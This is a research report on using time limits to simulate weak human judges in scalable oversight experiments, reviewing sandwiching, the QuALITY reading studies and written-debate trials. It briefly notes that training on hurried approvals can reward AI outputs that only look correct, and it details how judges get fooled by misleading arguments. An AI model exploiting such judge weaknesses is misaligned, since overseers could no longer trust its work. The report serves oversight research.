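# Time-limited human checking as a stand-in for weak judges of AI outputs

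## Why a short deadline is used to stand in for a weak judge

Time-limited human checking is an experimental method in AI safety research. Researchers show people answers from an AI system, give them a short deadline for each answer, and record how often they tell right answers from wrong ones. Most of these people could judge the answers properly without a deadline. The deadline deliberately makes them less accurate so that they can stand in for a weak judge, which is a person or model that must decide whether an answer is right but is less capable than the system that produced it.

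Weak judges matter because of scalable oversight, the problem of how to supervise an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisors are. Suppose the manager of a small delivery firm asks an AI model for a program that plans her drivers' routes. She could not have written the program herself, and she cannot tell from reading its four hundred lines of code and a page of explanation whether it will still work when two vans are off the road. She still has to accept or reject it. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the same problem, with a model writing code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

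Developers also train models on verdicts like hers. If she approves a program that only looks right, training rewards the model for writing programs that only look right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper about handing safety research over to AI agents, argues bluntly that on tasks that are sufficiently hard to supervise, a human's approval is no sign that the work is correct.

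### Three ways to weaken a judge

The case that worries researchers most is a system that outclasses every available expert, but experiments on that case face two obstacles. First, as Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, no AI system at the time broadly exceeded human abilities, and existing systems differed in many ways from the future ones that researchers wanted to learn about. This obstacle has shrunk as models have improved. Second, an experimenter has to know the right answers to score a judge, and if an answer is beyond every expert, there may be nobody who can provide it. Some tasks can be scored without an expert, as Go can by wins and losses, but a developer can train on those results and has little need of a human judge.

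In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way around this that she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for a method that lets the less capable group reproduce the more capable group's judgments. In one of Cotra's three examples, people who cannot code would try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. In another, people who know very little economics or physics would try to match specialists at training a model to answer long questions in the field. In the third, people who speak only English or only French would try to match bilinguals at training a translation model. The less capable group might get help from other models or split the problem among many people, but it may not use the experts' knowledge. In Bowman and colleagues' version,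 the experts take part only at the end of each cycle, when they grade the other group's results.

Cotra wanted to do this with present models as practice. Developers will eventually have to oversee systems that are better than nearly everyone at nearly everything, and she thought it safer to encounter the difficulties early, while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers have time to study what went wrong. In all three of her examples, the lower group lacks knowledge, not time.

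The most direct way to get a weak judge is to choose less skilled people, as Cotra suggested, and researchers still do this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used laypeople to judge debates in which two copies of an AI model argued for opposite answers. The topics were scientific and technical developments that the general public knows little about, such as 3D-printed organs. Before reading any argument, the judges picked the true statement out of two about 48% of the time, no better than guessing. But an experimenter cannot adjust people's ignorance at will, and a topic obscure enough that laypeople have to guess may also be obscure to the person writing the answer key. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources but had no domain experts verify them.

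Another way to weaken the judge is to hide information. The model reads a whole document and the judge sees only part of it, or none, which creates an information gap. Several earlier debate experiments did this, mostly with QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long stories. As Carro and colleagues point out, reading such a story is not an especially complex task. The judge would no longer be weak if given the full text.

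The remaining way is to cut the time. Bowman and colleagues used a deadline and a lack of knowledge side by side in one paper. For one task they gave people exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark that runs up to professional level, and relied on most people not knowing the material. For the other they gave people five minutes to answer a question about a QuALITY story that ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. (This deadline hides information too, since a reader who has not finished the story has not seen all of it.)

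Experimenters use a deadline mostly for practical reasons. It costs nothing to impose, and they don't have to recruit and screen both novices and experts. The task can be an easy one whose correct answers are not in doubt. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave people 45 seconds to check solutions to grade-school maths problems. Experimenters can also vary the limit, for example from one minute to ten, and see what changes. The same people can serve in every condition, which is hard to arrange when the conditions differ by expertise, such as whether someone knows economics.

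A deadline does not weaken everyone equally. In the story task of Bowman and colleagues, one of the five participants answered 89% of the questions correctly without help, while the other four averaged 49%. The researchers judged this person to be an unusually talented speed-reader, though they could not fully rule out cheating, and excluded the data. They also excluded someone from the exam task for knowing too much, so the problem is not limited to deadlines.

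### The terms, and a hundred judgments

In this report, a checker is the human participant who judges an output in an experiment. Legibility is how well people can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones by reading them. Kirchner and colleagues count outputs as legible if people accept the correct ones and cannot be fooled by similar-looking incorrect ones. Legibility also depends on the output format, which is how an answer and its support are presented to the checker, such as plain steps, highlighted steps, a graph, or a debate.

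Checkability is the same property with a smaller AI model as the checker. Kirchner and colleagues define it by two conditions borrowed from the theory of mathematical proof systems. Completeness requires the model writing the solutions to get every problem right and the smaller model to accept all of those solutions. Soundness requires the smaller model to reject every wrong solution that any model of the writer's type could produce, including a model trying to fool it. No real system fully meets either condition, so in practice the researchers look for a writer that is usually right and a checker that accepts most correct solutions and few wrong ones.

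That last quantity has a name. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that checkers accept as right, and some papers call it the false positive rate. Take 100 invented judgments, half of them on correct solutions and half on wrong ones:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution is correct | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Solution is wrong | 20 | 30 | 50 |

The checker's accuracy is 75% (45 correct acceptances plus 30 correct rejections out of 100), and the false acceptance rate is 40% (20 of the 50 wrong solutions). A more suspicious checker might accept only 30 of the correct solutions and 5 of the wrong ones. Accuracy would still be 75% (30 correct acceptances plus 45 correct rejections), but the false acceptance rate would fall to 10%. The delivery manager would do much better with the second checker if a bad program could strand her vans, and perhaps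 worse if she mainly needs some program by Friday.

Accuracy also depends on the share of solutions that are correct. If 90 of the 100 were correct and the first checker accepted correct and wrong solutions at the same rates as before, she would accept 81 of the correct ones and 4 of the 10 wrong ones. Her accuracy would rise to 87%, even though her false acceptance rate would still be 40%. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of wrong answers in the set and, ideally, the false acceptance rate.

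A time limit is the longest a checker may spend on one item before having to answer, and it binds if checkers would otherwise have taken longer. A ten-minute limit would not bind for a two-line sum. The 45-second limit in the maths study seems intended to bind, because the instructions warned checkers that they might not have time to read everything. An output's length is a poor guide to whether a limit will bind. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), an analysis of how researchers work with AI, notes that a brief reply may rest on an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long synthesis of familiar material may be easy to assess. To find out whether a limit binds, an experimenter needs to know how long people take on the same items without one.

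A capability gap is a difference in skill or knowledge between the judge and the system judged, which extra time alone may not close. The delivery manager could spend all weekend on her four hundred lines and understand them no better. Given a year, she might learn to program, but that would change her skill as a judge. A deadline also makes a person get answers wrong, which looks similar from the outside, but it does not create a capability gap.

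### Speed and accuracy

People who decide quickly tend to make more mistakes, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI output and disinformation, asked participants to judge whether pieces of content were true. Half of the judgments took 34 seconds or less, and 67.3% of those were correct, compared with 74.1% of the slower ones. But the participants set their own pace, and the study reports the difference as descriptive only. Careful people may be slower, or checkers may answer quickly because they have already decided to trust the source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a mathematical model of the time that AI saves, assumes this second effect, so a worker who overrates the AI spends less time checking and misses more errors. An experimenter who assigns the time limits, ideally at random, can measure the effect of time itself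 because the checkers no longer choose their pace. More time may not always be better. AISI lists it as an open question whether giving raters longer to reflect helps or hurts training overall, since slower raters produce fewer judgments, and adds that people do best to decide quickly on both very easy and very hard choices.

### Weak judges and busy ones

An experimenter might instead impose a deadline because real reviewers are in a hurry. A doctor with a full waiting room or a programmer with thirty changes to approve before lunch may have the skill the job needs but not enough time to use it. Institutional lists of the problems with human oversight separate lack of time from lack of skill. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists "limited attention and throughput" and "expertise-limited verification" as two of five bottlenecks in human supervision.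 *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, another part of AISI's research agenda, also lists expertise, cost and time as separate limits on human evaluation.

The same person can lack both the knowledge and the time to check an AI's work. In *Quick Build, Careful Check* (2026), a study of AI use at hackathons (events where teams build software against the clock), participants gave two reasons for failing to check what the AI had written. They could not reliably judge whether the output was correct in fields they did not fully understand. And under time pressure, people who normally preferred to review code in small chunks accepted larger chunks with less scrutiny. An extra day would have helped with the time pressure but might not have helped participants judge work in unfamiliar fields.

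The two uses of a deadline require different evidence. To copy working conditions, the experimenter finds out how long reviewers actually get and tests that. If they get five minutes, the relevant result is their accuracy at five minutes, whatever kind of mistakes they make. If the deadline stands in for low ability, its length alone does not show how weak a judge it represents. The result applies to weak judges only if a competent person in a hurry makes roughly the same kinds of mistakes as a less able person with enough time. Papers do not always make clear which purpose the deadline serves, and readers can easily mistake a result about busy people for one about weak judges.

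A short deadline may be a poor stand-in for a weak judge when comparing output formats. Suppose a solution explains every technical term as it goes. A novice with an hour might learn enough from it to catch an error, while an expert with 45 seconds would run out of time halfway down the page. A terse solution with the key step in bold could help the expert but leave the novice as lost as before. The terse format would then do better in an experiment with a single short deadline, and a developer who wanted outputs that weak judges can check would pick the wrong format.

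How far a deadline can stand in for a weak judge depends on two questions. The first is whether testing accuracy at several time limits distinguishes output formats better than testing it at one. A format that is merely quick to read should lose its lead as people get more time, while one that helps them understand should keep it, and accuracy at a single time limit can't distinguish the two. The second is whether hurried people accept the same wrong answers as less able people, and for the same reasons, or only reach a similar score.

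## Questions about a long story with five minutes to answer

A reader commenting on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* suggested an easier way to set up sandwiching, which was to give people who can do the task too little time to do it. Bowman and colleagues tried this a year later. They used a set of reading questions whose creators had already set a much shorter time limit for a different purpose.

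### Readers with 45 seconds

For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) wanted reading questions that a language model could not answer by finding one matching sentence. They collected 381 texts. Three-quarters were fiction, mostly old science fiction, and most of the rest were magazine articles. The texts average about 5,000 tokens including punctuation, or roughly 4,000 words. Writers, many of them with a background in teaching or literature, then wrote four-option multiple-choice questions about the texts.

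To find out which questions required real reading, the researchers had people answer them under a time limit. An annotator first read the question and the options with no time pressure. She then pressed a button and the text appeared for 40 seconds, while she could skim it or search for keywords. Once it disappeared, she had five more seconds to choose an answer, and a blank counted as wrong. Five annotators answered each question this way and got 48.2% right on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

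The answer key came from people without a deadline. Three or five annotators per question read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it, which took them 50 to 60 minutes. Their majority vote, together with the question writer's answer, determined the key. Pang and colleagues removed questions that produced no majority or that most annotators found ambiguous, which left 6,737 of 7,620. As a check, three new annotators answered 367 of the remaining questions without a time limit, and their majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time.

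The timed and untimed annotators came from the same pool of 45 people, all of whom had passed a reading test that about 70% of applicants failed. These were competent readers, and the deadline cost them something like 40 percentage points. (A single untimed annotator agreed with the key 91.2% of the time, which is a fairer comparison with the 48.2% than a majority vote is, though a slightly flattering one because the annotators' own votes helped to set the key.)

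Pang and colleagues call a question hard if most of the timed annotators missed it, which was true of 3,360 questions, or 49.9%. People with enough time still answered 89.1% of the hard questions correctly, against 97.0% of the others, so most of the difficulty disappears once the reader has an hour. Untimed annotators judged that 26.1% of the hard questions needed at least a third of the text, compared with 21.7% of the others, so the hard questions did not depend on much more of it. Much of the difficulty under the time limit probably came from having too little time to find the relevant paragraph.

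The time limit lowered accuracy more on some questions than on others. Pang and colleagues included some questions that one keyword search could settle, such as who spoke a certain line, to check that annotators were trying. Annotators got 83.8% of those right in the same 45 seconds. Accuracy also depended on practice, rising on the ordinary questions from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last. Pang and colleagues attributed the rise to better search strategies, but they were also dropping weak annotators along the way, which may account for some of it.

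Someone can score in the high forties while knowing little of the story. One of the models that Pang and colleagues trained on such questions was given only the question and the four options, not the story, and still picked the right answer 43.3% of the time.

### Five minutes, or an unfamiliar subject

Bowman and colleagues hired ten people through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. Five answered MMLU exam questions with no time limit, and the other five had five minutes for each QuALITY question. Everyone did 100 questions with an AI assistant and then a different 100 without it or any other outside resource. The assistant was a chat model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and participants could talk to it however they liked. In the story task, the assistant had the full text and participants could scroll through it. When the five minutes ran out, the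 software submitted whichever answer was selected.

| | Exam questions, no time limit | Story questions, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people alone | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
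| Experts, or readers with enough time | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Votes from more confident people counted for more. The 90% for experts is only the MMLU paper's estimate of what a committee of specialists would score.

Five minutes was too short to read the whole story. Brysbaert (2024) pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words a minute on average, with most between 200 and 320. At those speeds, a person reads 1,000 to 1,600 words in five minutes. Bowman and colleagues put the stories at about 5,000 words, so most people could read between a fifth and a third of one, and less if they stopped to think about the question.

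Yet Bowman and colleagues' participants scored 48.6% with five minutes, hardly better than the 48.2% that Pang and colleagues' annotators scored in 45 seconds. The extra four minutes may still have helped, since the two studies differed in other ways. Pang and colleagues' annotators read the question before the clock started, received a bonus for every correct answer, and had many rounds of practice. Bowman and colleagues started the clock when the page opened, paid nothing extra for accuracy, and left their best reader out of the average. The two scores therefore don't belong on the same time–accuracy curve, which plots a group's accuracy against the time allowed.

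The assistant's scores are now out of date, and the 2022 study remains useful mainly for its data on the people. The experiment needed a model that beat hurried readers but still made frequent mistakes, and in 2022 a short story was long enough to produce that result. By October 2026, *VELD-QA* (2026), a test of how well models find evidence in long documents, included documents of more than 100 pages. Even at that length, the three strongest models did slightly better with the whole document than with a few retrieved pages.

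### The two people who were left out

The human averages in the table cover four participants per task. They exclude the suspected speed-reader, who scored 89% alone on the stories, and the person who knew too much for the exam task, who scored 84% alone, compared with 57% for the others. Both scored higher than the assistant's best result on its own.

The 89% score is close to what one of Pang and colleagues' annotators achieved with most of an hour for each text. If the person read every story through, they read 800 to 1,000 words a minute, depending on whose estimate of the length is right. But *So much to read, so little time*, a review of the science behind speed-reading courses and apps, concludes that people are unlikely to double or triple their normal speed and still understand a text as well. Skimming can give moderate comprehension quickly. If the person was honest, a likelier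 explanation is that they were very good at guessing where in a story the answer would be and read only that part.

Everyone in the group had the same five minutes, but one person scored nearly as well as an unhurried reader, while the other four got about a third of the way from guessing to the score of unhurried readers. Averaging all five would have given 57%, which describes none of them. Differences in ordinary reading speed cannot explain the gap, because even someone at the fast end of Brysbaert's range would have read only about a third of the story. How much a time limit weakens a judge depends on how well that person can search and skim, a skill that has little to do with what the experimenter wanted to take away.

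People also differ in knowledge, as the exam task showed, and an experimenter can ask them beforehand whether they have studied law or medicine. But few people know how well they answer questions about stories they have not finished. The experimenter could measure this in a practice round and then give each person their own time limit, chosen so that everyone scores about the same without help. Those limits would need adjusting as people improved, since Pang and colleagues' annotators gained almost 20 points over the rounds.

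Leaving the two people out was reasonable because sandwiching needs participants who are worse at the task than the model, and these two were better. But it also narrows the claim. The results show that an assistant helped people who did worse than the model under the five-minute limit, not that it helps people with five minutes in general. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge this, calling it a "real but unavoidable selection effect" that makes it harder to see cases where help fails.

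In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had online workers check facts in AI-written sentences, some with the help of an AI fact-checker. Seeing only the evidence it had found helped workers at first, but that benefit disappeared as they got better with practice, and versions that steered them more strongly towards a verdict made them less accurate. A chat assistant that was right 59% of the time might likewise have failed to help a reader who scores 89% alone, or made that reader less accurate.

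Excluding the fifth reader does not explain the improvement, though. The four remaining readers gained an average of 28 points with the assistant. The fifth could have gained 11 at most, which would have lowered the average gain to about 25. Even if the fifth reader's score had fallen to 77% with help, the average gain would have been about 20 points. Bad luck is also unlikely to explain the other four readers' low unaided scores, because luck moves a person's score on 100 questions by about five points, and they scored 40 points below the fifth.

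### Comparing the help in the two tasks

The assistant raised people's scores by 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the story questions, so in points it helped people short of time more than people short of knowledge. However, the gap between the story readers and unhurried readers was also larger than the gap between the exam takers and experts. The assistant closed 55% of the gap on the exam and 63% on the stories, a small difference with only four people per task. The difference was larger in the votes, with 50% of the gap closed on the exam and 83% on the stories.

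The two groups differed more clearly in how they used the assistant. Readers asked it to quote the passage containing the answer, then searched the story to check that the quotation was real. Even when it only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive word they could look up. The exam group had no text to search. They asked for definitions and facts, reset the conversation, and put each option to the assistant as a separate true-or-false question to see whether its answers were consistent. One participant did this with a question about a 1939 experiment on leadership styles. The assistant wrongly denied that authoritarian leadership had produced the most work, and the participant picked democratic leadership. Checking for consistency didn't help because the assistant was wrong in every conversation, and the participant had nothing else to check it against.

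People's confidence fits this account. Without help, the exam group was 54% confident on average and 57% right, so they had a fair idea of what they knew. The assistant made them slightly overconfident, at 80% confident and 75% right. The readers were underconfident without it, at 38% confident and 49% right, but with it their confidence closely matched their accuracy, at 75% and 77%.

Later work casts doubt on how much checking participants did in the exam task. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' data along with a replication. On the exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one, and the difference was larger in the replication. On the story questions there was no such relation in either dataset. People ask more about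 questions they find difficult, so the pattern doesn't prove that talking to the assistant did harm. Recchia and colleagues suggest that much of the gain on the exam could come from participants answering the questions they knew and copying the assistant on the rest.

Some rough arithmetic supports them. Suppose a person knows the answers to 43% of the exam questions and guesses the rest. She will score 57% alone, as the participants did. If she copies the assistant instead of guessing, and it is right 57% of the time on those questions too, she will score 76%. The participants scored 75.4%. The same calculation for the story questions gives 72%, and the readers scored 76.8%. The extra five points might come from looking up quotations, but with only 100 questions they might also be chance. The calculation probably overstates the gain from copying, because an assistant is likely to do worse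 than usual on the questions that people find hard.

The copying rule works only while people know things that the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues tested this with 192 people and questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, chosen so that participants would know little about them. Each question had two options, and there was no tight deadline. People scored 55% alone, the model 75%, and people with the model 71%, significantly worse than if they had accepted its answer every time. So the exam arm succeeded in 2022 partly because its participants were not very weak judges to begin with. This objection applies less to the story arm, since nobody brings prior knowledge of an obscure science fiction story. But readers did well partly because they could look things up in the text, and a judge facing a real capability gap may not understand what she finds there.

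Pooling the answers of four unaided people by vote raised the exam score by nine points and the story score by just over one. Perhaps the exam group had studied different subjects and could fill each other's gaps, while the hurried readers tended to miss the same things. When people had the assistant, a vote added about three points on the exam and nine on the stories. Perhaps the exam group had all accepted the same false claims from the assistant, while the readers' remaining mistakes were more varied. These explanations are guesses based on a handful of people.

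These comparisons can't settle whether a lack of time and a lack of knowledge are the same kind of weakness, because too much else differed between the groups. The questions covered different material, different people answered them, and only one group could consult a source. The deadline also reduced the help readers got from the assistant. They exchanged about six messages with it per question, compared with eleven in the exam group, and hardly ever reset the conversation. Even equal gains would not have shown that the two weaknesses are equivalent, since one group could have gained by checking quotations and the other by copying. Participants also chose one of four answers instead of accepting or rejecting a single one, so the experiment gives no false acceptance rate for either group.

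A fairer test would hold the questions fixed. Specialists could answer law questions under a time limit while laypeople answered the same questions without one, with the limit set so that both groups scored equally well alone. Both would then get the same assistant. If one group gained much more than the other, the deadline would be a poor substitute for lack of knowledge, at least on those questions. If both gained equally, the experimenter would still need to compare the wrong answers they chose. Bowman and colleagues wanted to show that such experiments were feasible, and they did not design theirs to make this comparison. Earlier in 2022, two other experiments also used QuALITY stories and short deadlines, but they gave people written arguments for competing answers instead of a chat assistant.

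## Judging written debates in 60 seconds to five minutes

Both experiments tested debate, an oversight method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone will recognise it once a debater points it out. Language models handled long texts poorly in early 2022, so the researchers hired people to write the arguments.

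### Ninety seconds with a story and two arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, needed questions whose answers people could not easily check. They used QuALITY's long stories, where anyone can find the answer given enough time, and limited the time. Dense technical texts would also have worked, with checkers who lacked the expertise.

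Fourteen freelance writers read the stories in full. For each question, they argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters and supported it with one to three short quotations, or snippets, from the story. They were not told which answer was correct. When a checker picked the answer a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

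The checkers (debate papers usually call them judges) were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk who had scored above 90% on a reading test. They could study the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second clock, which made the full story appear. Depending on the condition, they saw the story alone, with both writers' snippets, or with snippets and arguments. Clicking on a snippet took them to its place in the text. When the clock ran out, everything disappeared except the question and answers, and they had 30 more seconds to choose. Many answered early.

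| | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time after starting the clock | 69 seconds | 54 seconds | 57 seconds |
| Accuracy when the wrong answer had tempted hurried readers and full readers | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Accuracy when it had tempted only hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Accuracy when it had tempted only full readers | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

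The accuracy rows differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer. Some wrong answers were the ones most 45-second readers chose when Pang and colleagues built QuALITY, some were the ones most people who read the full story judged the best decoy, and about half were both. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Taken together, the rows put accuracy somewhere between 65% and 69% with the story alone. Adding snippets raised it to about 73%, but adding arguments to the snippets did not help, with accuracy at 70% or 71%.

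Parrish and colleagues expected the answers that had fooled hurried readers to fool their own hurried checkers most often. In all three conditions, the checkers were fooled more often by answers that had tempted only people who read the full text, and the researchers had no compelling explanation. Chance may be part of the reason. Each question had only five hurried readers, so three of them would sometimes pick the same wrong answer by luck, making it look more tempting than it was.

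The median times show that checkers often finished before the time limit. When snippets were on the screen, half of the answers came within a minute, though checkers had 90 seconds. Checkers came closest to using all their time when they had only the story and had to search it themselves.

Checkers also probably did not read everything they were given. Two arguments and the usual number of snippets, all at full length, come to about 380 words, which would take nearly 90 seconds to read at Brysbaert's estimated average speed for fiction. The arguments alone would take about 40 seconds, but adding them lengthened the median time by only three seconds. Many of the arguments may have been shorter than the maximum, but checkers probably also skimmed them or spent less time on the snippets. In a survey afterwards, 51 of 91 checkers reported using the arguments and 21 reported ignoring them, some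 because they had found them too misleading. The two groups were about equally accurate. Checkers who reported reading the snippets did significantly better than those who did not.

### A pilot with three time limits

While the writers were still working, Parrish and colleagues tested different time limits on a smaller group of 55 checkers, 42 of whom took part in all three rounds. This pilot is one of the few direct tests of several deadlines on the same kind of task. Five checkers judged each question. The checkers had passed a harder screening than the later group, with a 3,500-word reading test followed by timed practice judgments.

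In round one, every checker had 60 seconds. Several complained that they could not finish reading the arguments, so in round two the researchers raised the limit to 90 seconds for half the questions. Accuracy rose very little. In round three, they allowed 90 seconds for half the questions and 120 for the other half.

The paper shows the accuracies in a chart, without numbers, and its two descriptions of them differ slightly. According to its discussion section, limits between 60 and 120 seconds made virtually no difference, and people were if anything slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. According to its appendix, accuracy did increase with longer limits, mostly when checkers had only the story. Both could be true if accuracy rose slightly between 60 and 90 seconds and then fell a little at 120. Either way, the effect was small, and it was largest in the story-only condition,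 where the later checkers used most of their time.

No round included both the shortest and the longest limit, so comparing 60 seconds with 120 also means comparing round one with round three. The checkers had more practice by round three, which should have made the longer limit look better than it was. In the main study, practice added about four points. But the writers had practised too. They received feedback after every round and earned five times as much for a successful deception as for a successful defence of the truth, so the misleading arguments may have become harder to resist. Comparisons within a round are more reliable, but each covers a difference of only 30 seconds.

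The published dataset has 1,472 questions. If they were spread evenly over the rounds, each half-round contained about 245 questions and 1,200 judgments. With that much data, chance would typically move the difference between two halves by two or three points, depending on how the judgments were divided among the conditions. The pilot could therefore easily have missed a gain of three points, but it would probably have detected a gain of ten.

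All three time limits may have been too short. At an average reading speed, a checker gets through about 5% of a 5,000-word story in one minute and 10% in two, which is little use if the answer depends on something in the rest. Parrish and colleagues considered this explanation but were not convinced, because they would then have expected more variation between checkers, with fast readers benefiting from the extra minute. Still, accuracy must rise with enough time, since people who read the whole story answer about nine in ten questions correctly. If accuracy did not improve between one and two minutes, that would mean checkers had already found what a quick search can find and needed to read at length to do better.

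Checkers also had a financial reason not to use all their time. They earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents if they were right. The researchers estimated that a checker who spent 90 seconds per question, including reading time, and got 65% right would earn $16.40 an hour. If she spent 30 seconds more on each question, she would need 99% accuracy to keep the same hourly pay. The researchers had chosen low base pay and a generous bonus to discourage guessing, but anyone paid by the question does better by stopping early, as long as there is another question to move on to. The checkers still seem to have tried, moving on once more searching looked unlikely to be worthwhile. In the main study, the researchers mixed in questions with an obviously wrong option, and the median checker got 89% of those right.

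Payment and the length of the stories together probably explain most of the flat result. A longer limit gives extra time only to people who would have used up the shorter one, and most people had already answered by 90 seconds. The pilot therefore compared how much time checkers were allowed, and provides little evidence of how well they would have done if they had worked for two full minutes. The main study doesn't settle this either. Its slower checkers were no more accurate on average than its faster ones, but they chose their own pace.

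On this task and at this pay, judges performed practically the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use shorter time limits to simulate weaker judges.

### Setting the limit from observed times

Later in 2022, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. The earlier attempt might have failed because the writers argued independently and never had to answer each other. Ten new writers each wrote replies to the existing arguments, quoting the story again where it helped.

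This time the researchers measured how long people took before they chose a limit. They hired 32 checkers through the freelancing site Upwork, favouring teachers, writers and lawyers. In a pilot, these checkers saw the snippets, with or without the arguments, and gave a verdict with no time limit and no access to the story. They gave another verdict after the rebuttals. Finally they could look at the story itself for up to five minutes and decide again. The researchers kept the 16 who were most accurate at that last stage and looked at their times:

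| Stage of the pilot | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments and snippets, or snippets only | 49 seconds | 73 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Rebuttals | 35 seconds | 56 seconds | 82 seconds |
| The story, up to five minutes | 54 seconds | 117 seconds | 195 seconds |

In the main experiment, a checker would read the opening material and search the story in one go. Parrish and colleagues added the third quartiles for those two stages, 101 and 195 seconds, and rounded the sum to five minutes per judgment. At least three-quarters of judgments should fit into that time, and probably more, since people who are slow at one stage will not always be slow at the other. The pilot's five-minute cap hides how long the slowest people would have taken, but it does not change the median or the third quartile used in this calculation.

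The experimenters chose a time limit that few checkers would reach. In the Upwork group, the median times for the opening material and the story add up to 190 seconds. An experimenter who wants to cut most of these checkers short can use the same figures to set a lower limit, such as 103 seconds, the sum of the first quartiles. The Mechanical Turk workers, who had similar material and a 90-second clock in view, typically finished in under a minute, but a 90-second limit would probably have stopped most of the Upwork group. Without such a pilot, nobody can tell whether a five-minute limit is harsh or generous, and the answer will differ from one group of checkers to another.

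Selecting the best half of the checkers is a drawback if they are supposed to stand in for weak judges. The researchers in the two-turn study chose the people who were most accurate after a few minutes with the story, which favours those who search and skim well. They did this because their data were noisy and careless answers would have added more noise. Bowman and colleagues, by contrast, excluded a reader with these skills.

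In the main experiment, checkers moved a slider towards one answer or left it in the middle to abstain. A wrong answer cost them money. At first the bonuses made it worth answering if they were at least 60% sure. Many checkers were more confident than expected, so the researchers changed the bonuses to reward answering only at 75% or above. The results before the rebuttals were:

| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
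|---|---|---|---|
| Answer if 60% sure: story and snippets | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| Answer if 60% sure: story, snippets and arguments | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| Answer if 75% sure: story and snippets | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| Answer if 75% sure: story, snippets and arguments | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |

The arguments again did not help. Under the looser rule, checkers who saw them were wrong slightly more often, though the difference was not statistically significant. Rebuttals made little difference. Under that rule, the share of correct answers stayed at 74.8% without arguments and fell from 72.8% to 72.2% with them.

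Checkers in the 60-to-120-second pilot complained that they had too little time to read the arguments, so the pilot could not show whether the arguments would help people who finished them. Five minutes was enough time to finish them, but checkers still scored two or three points higher without them, about the same difference as at 90 seconds in the single-turn study. Overall accuracy was higher with five minutes. If every abstention counts as a coin toss, checkers with snippets scored about 79% with five minutes, compared with about 73% in the single-turn study. But the Upwork checkers were a selected group with different incentives, so the six-point difference cannot all be attributed to the extra time.

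When the researchers read a sample of the debates closely, they found that some questions had one plainly false answer, while others, such as those about a story's mood, were open to interpretation and both sides had a case. They suspected that the interpretive questions made these debates especially hard to judge.

### Hiding the story instead

A year later, researchers in the same group at New York University dropped the deadline. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) argued that checkers in the earlier design might learn as much from skimming the story for ninety seconds as from the debate, which gave them little reason to pay attention to the arguments. So they gave checkers unlimited time but did not let them read the story. A checker saw the question, two answers, what the debaters wrote, and the passages they quoted from the story, which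 the software marked as genuine. She could put questions to the debaters and decided herself when to stop.

The debaters were mostly members of the university's debating team. Checkers picked the correct answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% in a condition called consultancy, where a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

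Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the design with AI models as the debaters. Their checkers were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy, and 60% when they saw only the question and the answers. The researchers said they hid the story because a judge who knows as much as the debaters can disregard the transcript and answer from her own knowledge. Michael and colleagues gave a similar reason.

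Withholding the text from checkers creates an information gap that even fast readers cannot close by skimming. The gap also remains whatever the checkers' pay or patience, whereas the 90-second limit had no effect on people who wanted to leave after 55 seconds. Experimenters can also set the size of the gap. In the study by Michael and colleagues, limits on quotation meant that each round could reveal at most 1.8% of an average story.

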